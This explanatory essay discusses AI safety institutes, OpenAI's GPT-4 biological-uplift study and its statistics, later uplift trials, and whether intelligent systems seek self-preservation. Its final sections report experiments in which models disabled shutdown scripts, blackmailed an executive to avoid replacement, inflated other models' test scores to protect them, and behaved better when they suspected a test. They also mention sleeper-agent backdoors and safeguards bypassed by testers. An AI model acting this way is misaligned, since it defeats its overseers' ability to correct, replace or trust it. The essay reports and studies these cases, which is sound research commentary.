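An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States had both announced one in November 2023, and in issue 50 Mowshowitz listed appointments at each without giving an opinion on them. Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser in Biden's White House, became director of the American institute. Elham Tabassi, who had led work on AI risk at the federal standards agency, became its chief technology officer. The British institute hired Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher from Google DeepMind, as research director.

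He said more about a British funding announcement, which he put at over £130 million in new money and over £230 million in total.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nine research hubs and a partnership with the US on responsible AI | Nearly £90 million |
| 21 projects to speed up the use of trustworthy AI | £19 million |
| Regulators | £10 million |
| Arts and Humanities Research Council | £2 million |
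| AI Safety Institute (announced earlier) | £100 million |

He pointed out that "investing in AI" can mean paying for safety or for capabilities. Money for capabilities can fund the use of existing AI or the development of more powerful systems, and only the latter adds much to the risks that concern him most. He judged this round to be mostly about capabilities, but aimed at clearly good uses in healthcare and science.

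The breakdown supports him. The new items in the table add up to about £121 million, a little less than his figure, and roughly 90% of that is for the hubs and projects. None of the money was for training a frontier model. But if the earlier £100 million is included, the institute accounts for about 45% of the total. The labels are also imprecise, since a project on "trustworthy" AI may do some safety work even if its main purpose is to raise productivity.

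The American institute outlasted the order that a November article in The Washington Times (2024) credited with creating it. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office, and that June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department presented the change as a move away from regulation, but the center kept testing models. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on the Chinese company DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions. This safety finding was also useful to the government, which wants other countries to buy American AI.

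Britain changed its institute's name too, to the AI Security Institute, in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. Irving stayed and became chief scientist. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that its testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. But they needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

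## The safety arguments: a bioweapons study and self-preservation

Safeguards against biological misuse matter most if a model could give an attacker something that the internet does not. On 31 January 2024, OpenAI published an experiment on this question, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It measured uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the internet alone. The paper concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive.

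A week before issue 50, Mowshowitz had called the company's conclusion misleading. He thought the results seemed to show that GPT-4 helped. In issue 50 he added a statistical argument by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of the biologists and half of the students to use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the rest to use only the internet, which made four groups of 25. Everyone worked alone on the same five research tasks. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, designed the tasks and graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

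With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points, though this may partly be because the models tend to write long answers. GPT-4 did not make people faster or more inventive, and they found the tasks just as hard.

The experts' larger gain in these figures could come from their knowledge, from the missing safeguards in the model they used, or from both. They had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, whereas the students had the ordinary version and spent time trying to get around its refusals.

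### The Bonferroni correction

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Anyone who runs enough tests at that threshold will get some false positives. The Bonferroni correction makes these less likely by dividing the threshold by the number of tests.

OpenAI compared the groups on each measure for each task, separately for experts and students. It does not state how many tests it corrected for. Accuracy alone would give 10 tests (five tasks for each of two kinds of participant), and all five measures would give 50. The table shows the effect of the correction in each case.

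| Number of tests | Threshold for each test | Chance of at least one false positive without the correction | Chance that one test at this threshold detects a real gain of half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 40% | 19% |
| 50 | 0.001 | 92% | 8% |

The third column assumes that the tests are independent and that the model has no effect. The last column assumes groups of 25 and the one-sided t-test that OpenAI used, which detects only improvement. The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person, and an effect of half a standard deviation is usually considered medium-sized. With 50 tests, a corrected test would miss an effect of that size more than nine times out of ten.

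None of the differences OpenAI found was significant after the correction. But OpenAI concedes in footnote C that if the researchers had tested only total accuracy, they would not have needed the correction and the difference would have been significant. The footnote gives no p-value (the probability of getting a result this strong by chance), and it is unclear whether it refers to the experts, the students or both.

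### Marcus's objection

Marcus argued that OpenAI should not have made the correction. It is meant for studies in which a scientist tries many comparisons and reports whichever one works, but OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether an LLM makes people more accurate. Marcus guessed that the mistake was not deliberate. Mowshowitz accepted the argument and wrote that techniques against p-hacking, the practice of running analyses until one looks significant, had hidden a real result.

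Marcus is mostly right. OpenAI had five measures and does not describe choosing a main one in advance, so a critic who picks accuracy after seeing that speed and inventiveness didn't improve is also, to a small extent, choosing a measure because of its result. But even correcting for accuracy and completeness among both experts and students would involve only four tests, with a threshold of 0.0125. The correction is also stricter than necessary when the tests overlap, as they did here because the same people did all five tasks.

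That overlap weakens one of Marcus's other arguments. The experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he compared to flipping five coins and getting five tails, a 1-in-32 chance. The comparison works only if the tasks are independent. If one group of 25 happened to contain better biologists, it would tend to lead on every task. If people's scores on different tasks had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of the GPT-4 group leading on all five would rise to 1 in 6, even if GPT-4 made no difference.

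Marcus also pointed out that on one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. He described the experts with GPT-4 as four times more likely to succeed. But if five of the 50 experts would have reached that score with or without GPT-4, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. He had also picked this task from five after seeing the results.

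Mowshowitz therefore overstated the case when he wrote that a variety of tests showed significance, since only the test of total accuracy clearly did. Another test that Marcus mentioned was a colleague's guess about what a more sophisticated analysis would find. His overall judgement was better. Mowshowitz thought Marcus was "more alarmed here than seems appropriate", but that some worry was clearly justified.

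OpenAI had conceded much of this. It warned that missing a real risk could do far more harm than a false alarm, and that its study could detect only very large effects. It even interpreted the results as a sign that GPT-4 without refusals may help experts find information. The phrase "at most" is the weak point, because a study this small cannot rule out a larger effect. Still, a statistically significant result would not have shown that GPT-4 was dangerous, because nobody knew how large an increase in scores would matter, and the participants only wrote answers.

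### Later trials

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied the question in a laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked without guidance on tasks that model a virology workflow. About half had only the internet, while the others also had the leading models of mid-2025, with some of the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

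The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The people with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks afterwards, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The pattern is similar to that in OpenAI's study, where most results favoured the model but the study was too small to be conclusive. The result is good evidence against a very large effect from those models.

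A co-author at METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. But four new frontier models came out during the trial.

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which a chatbot cannot teach. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that bad advice was also to blame. It re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat records for one task, which began with a planning step that needed only a computer. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the model group with getting this step right, but only 29 had used a plan that could work. Twelve people finished the task, which is 41% of those with a workable plan, compared with 21% of those originally credited with one. People who planned well may also have been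 better in the laboratory, so manual skill could still matter a lot. But the paper also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so a new trial might well find more uplift.

Novices gain much more when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered. That comparison favours the novices, because the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was also small, with ten people answering most of the written questions and 47 doing the programming tasks. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models.

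In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview's system card, the report on the model's tests published with it. It describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs, but no weapons expertise, had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each plan contained, any one of which would make the plan fail.

The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and wrote significantly better plans than the six who had only the internet. No plan was complete, and the best had two critical failures. Users of the newer Opus 4.6 averaged more failures (6.6) than users of the older Opus 4.5 (5.6), though the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

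Anthropic has since tried a different design, in which biologists and experts in using LLMs worked together on a harmless problem, defending a crop against disease. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that two of three teams of general biologists using Claude Mythos 5 had beaten all three teams that included plant-disease specialists. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 in September, the teams with specialists did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Every team had the model, so the exercise shows how far a model closes the gap between generalists and specialists, but not how much it helps either group. With only five or six teams each time, luck could easily change the order.

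Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new kind of weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on chemical and biological risk, agreed. But it criticized Anthropic for relying on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts and for not letting outsiders check the claim. Anthropic is less reassuring about existing knowledge. Its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, from August 2026, states that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", a much stronger statement than OpenAI made about GPT-4.

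*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which the AI company Reflection compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, an existing model, instead of with the internet. This is a sensible way to estimate how much risk one release adds. But if every developer compares its new model with an existing one, many small increases in risk could add up to a large one that no single trial detects.

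### Does intelligence bring self-preservation?

In 2016 Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, asked whether something could be intelligent without an instinct for self-preservation. A week before issue 50, he wrote that, "fortunately", the answer looked like yes. He seemed to be basing this on GPT-4, which was clever and showed no obvious wish to survive.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, replied that the concern was that a capable system with a long-term goal will usually try to keep existing in order to achieve it. He said there had never been a strong reason to expect a self-preservation instinct. In his view, GPT-4 showed how much a system can do without long-term planning, but was little evidence of whether such planning is safe.

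Bensinger linked to a 2023 post by Nate Soares, also of MIRI. Soares uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense: a system wants an outcome if it keeps bringing it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not it feels anything. A chess program wants to win in this sense, because it finds a new route whenever its opponent blocks the old one. Long projects run into unforeseen obstacles, so a system that can complete them must be good at getting back on course. Soares concluded that the ability to complete such projects comes with this kind of wanting. On this view, being shut down is one of the obstacles such a system would try to get around.

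Soares gives a reason to expect a system to resist shutdown by default, but he doesn't prove that training cannot remove this resistance. A system may work around every obstacle except the ones its makers have taught it to respect, just as a resourceful employee may still stop working on a project when the boss cancels it.

Mowshowitz agreed with Bensinger and gave two other reasons AI systems might try to preserve themselves. Models learn to imitate human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive, so they will sometimes act as if they had a survival instinct. Things that prefer to survive also tend to get preserved and copied more often. He thought Graham could have answered his own question in 2016, because some people lack the instinct and others kill themselves. These cases show that intelligence without self-preservation is possible, but not how common it would be among AI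 systems.

### Models facing shutdown or replacement

Later experiments have tested some of these ideas. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still disabled the script in 7 of 100.

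Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. The models had orders to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent this, but no indication of which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade then tried clearer instructions on more models. Some, including o3 and xAI's Grok 4, still sometimes resisted, and models resisted more when told they would never run again.

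Ambiguity probably explains most of the first result. That is a good reply to anyone who sees a survival instinct in the result, but a weaker one to Bensinger, who predicted that models would preserve themselves for the sake of a goal. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths problems is doing this, though on a much smaller scale than the long-term plans he had in mind.

Anthropic published an experiment in June 2025 whose results are harder to explain by ambiguous instructions. It put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email, where the models could discover that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and several models from other companies did so in about 80% or more. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not end it. However, the scenario was contrived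 and left the models few other ways to avoid replacement.

In one version, the emails stated that the new model would pursue the same goal as the old one, but most of the models still resorted to blackmail in some runs. Bensinger's argument does not predict this, since replacing the model did not threaten its goal, but Mowshowitz's point about imitation does, because many stories about AI feature machines that fight being switched off. In May 2026 Anthropic reached a similar view and blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive. It found that training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail.

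Another 2026 experiment also fits imitation better. Yujin Potter and colleagues at the University of California found that models sometimes protected other models from shutdown without being asked, for example by inflating their test scores. Protecting another model didn't help with the assigned task, but loyalty to a companion is common in human writing.

Anthropic reported that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 no longer blackmail in this test. This result is evidence against Soares's idea if it means that training can make a capable agent accept replacement. But models can often tell when they are being tested. In the 2025 experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often when it wrote that the scenario was a test than when it wrote that the scenario was real. A model can also behave well in tests and still have hidden bad behaviour. Developers can deliberately train "sleeper agents",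 models that act normally until they meet a trigger, and issue 50 linked to a guide to training them.

None of these experiments tests Mowshowitz's point about selection. For now, people decide which models survive, and a model that openly resisted shutdown would probably not last long. But a model can be selected for survival without resisting. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who were attached to it protested, and the company restored it for subscribers within days.
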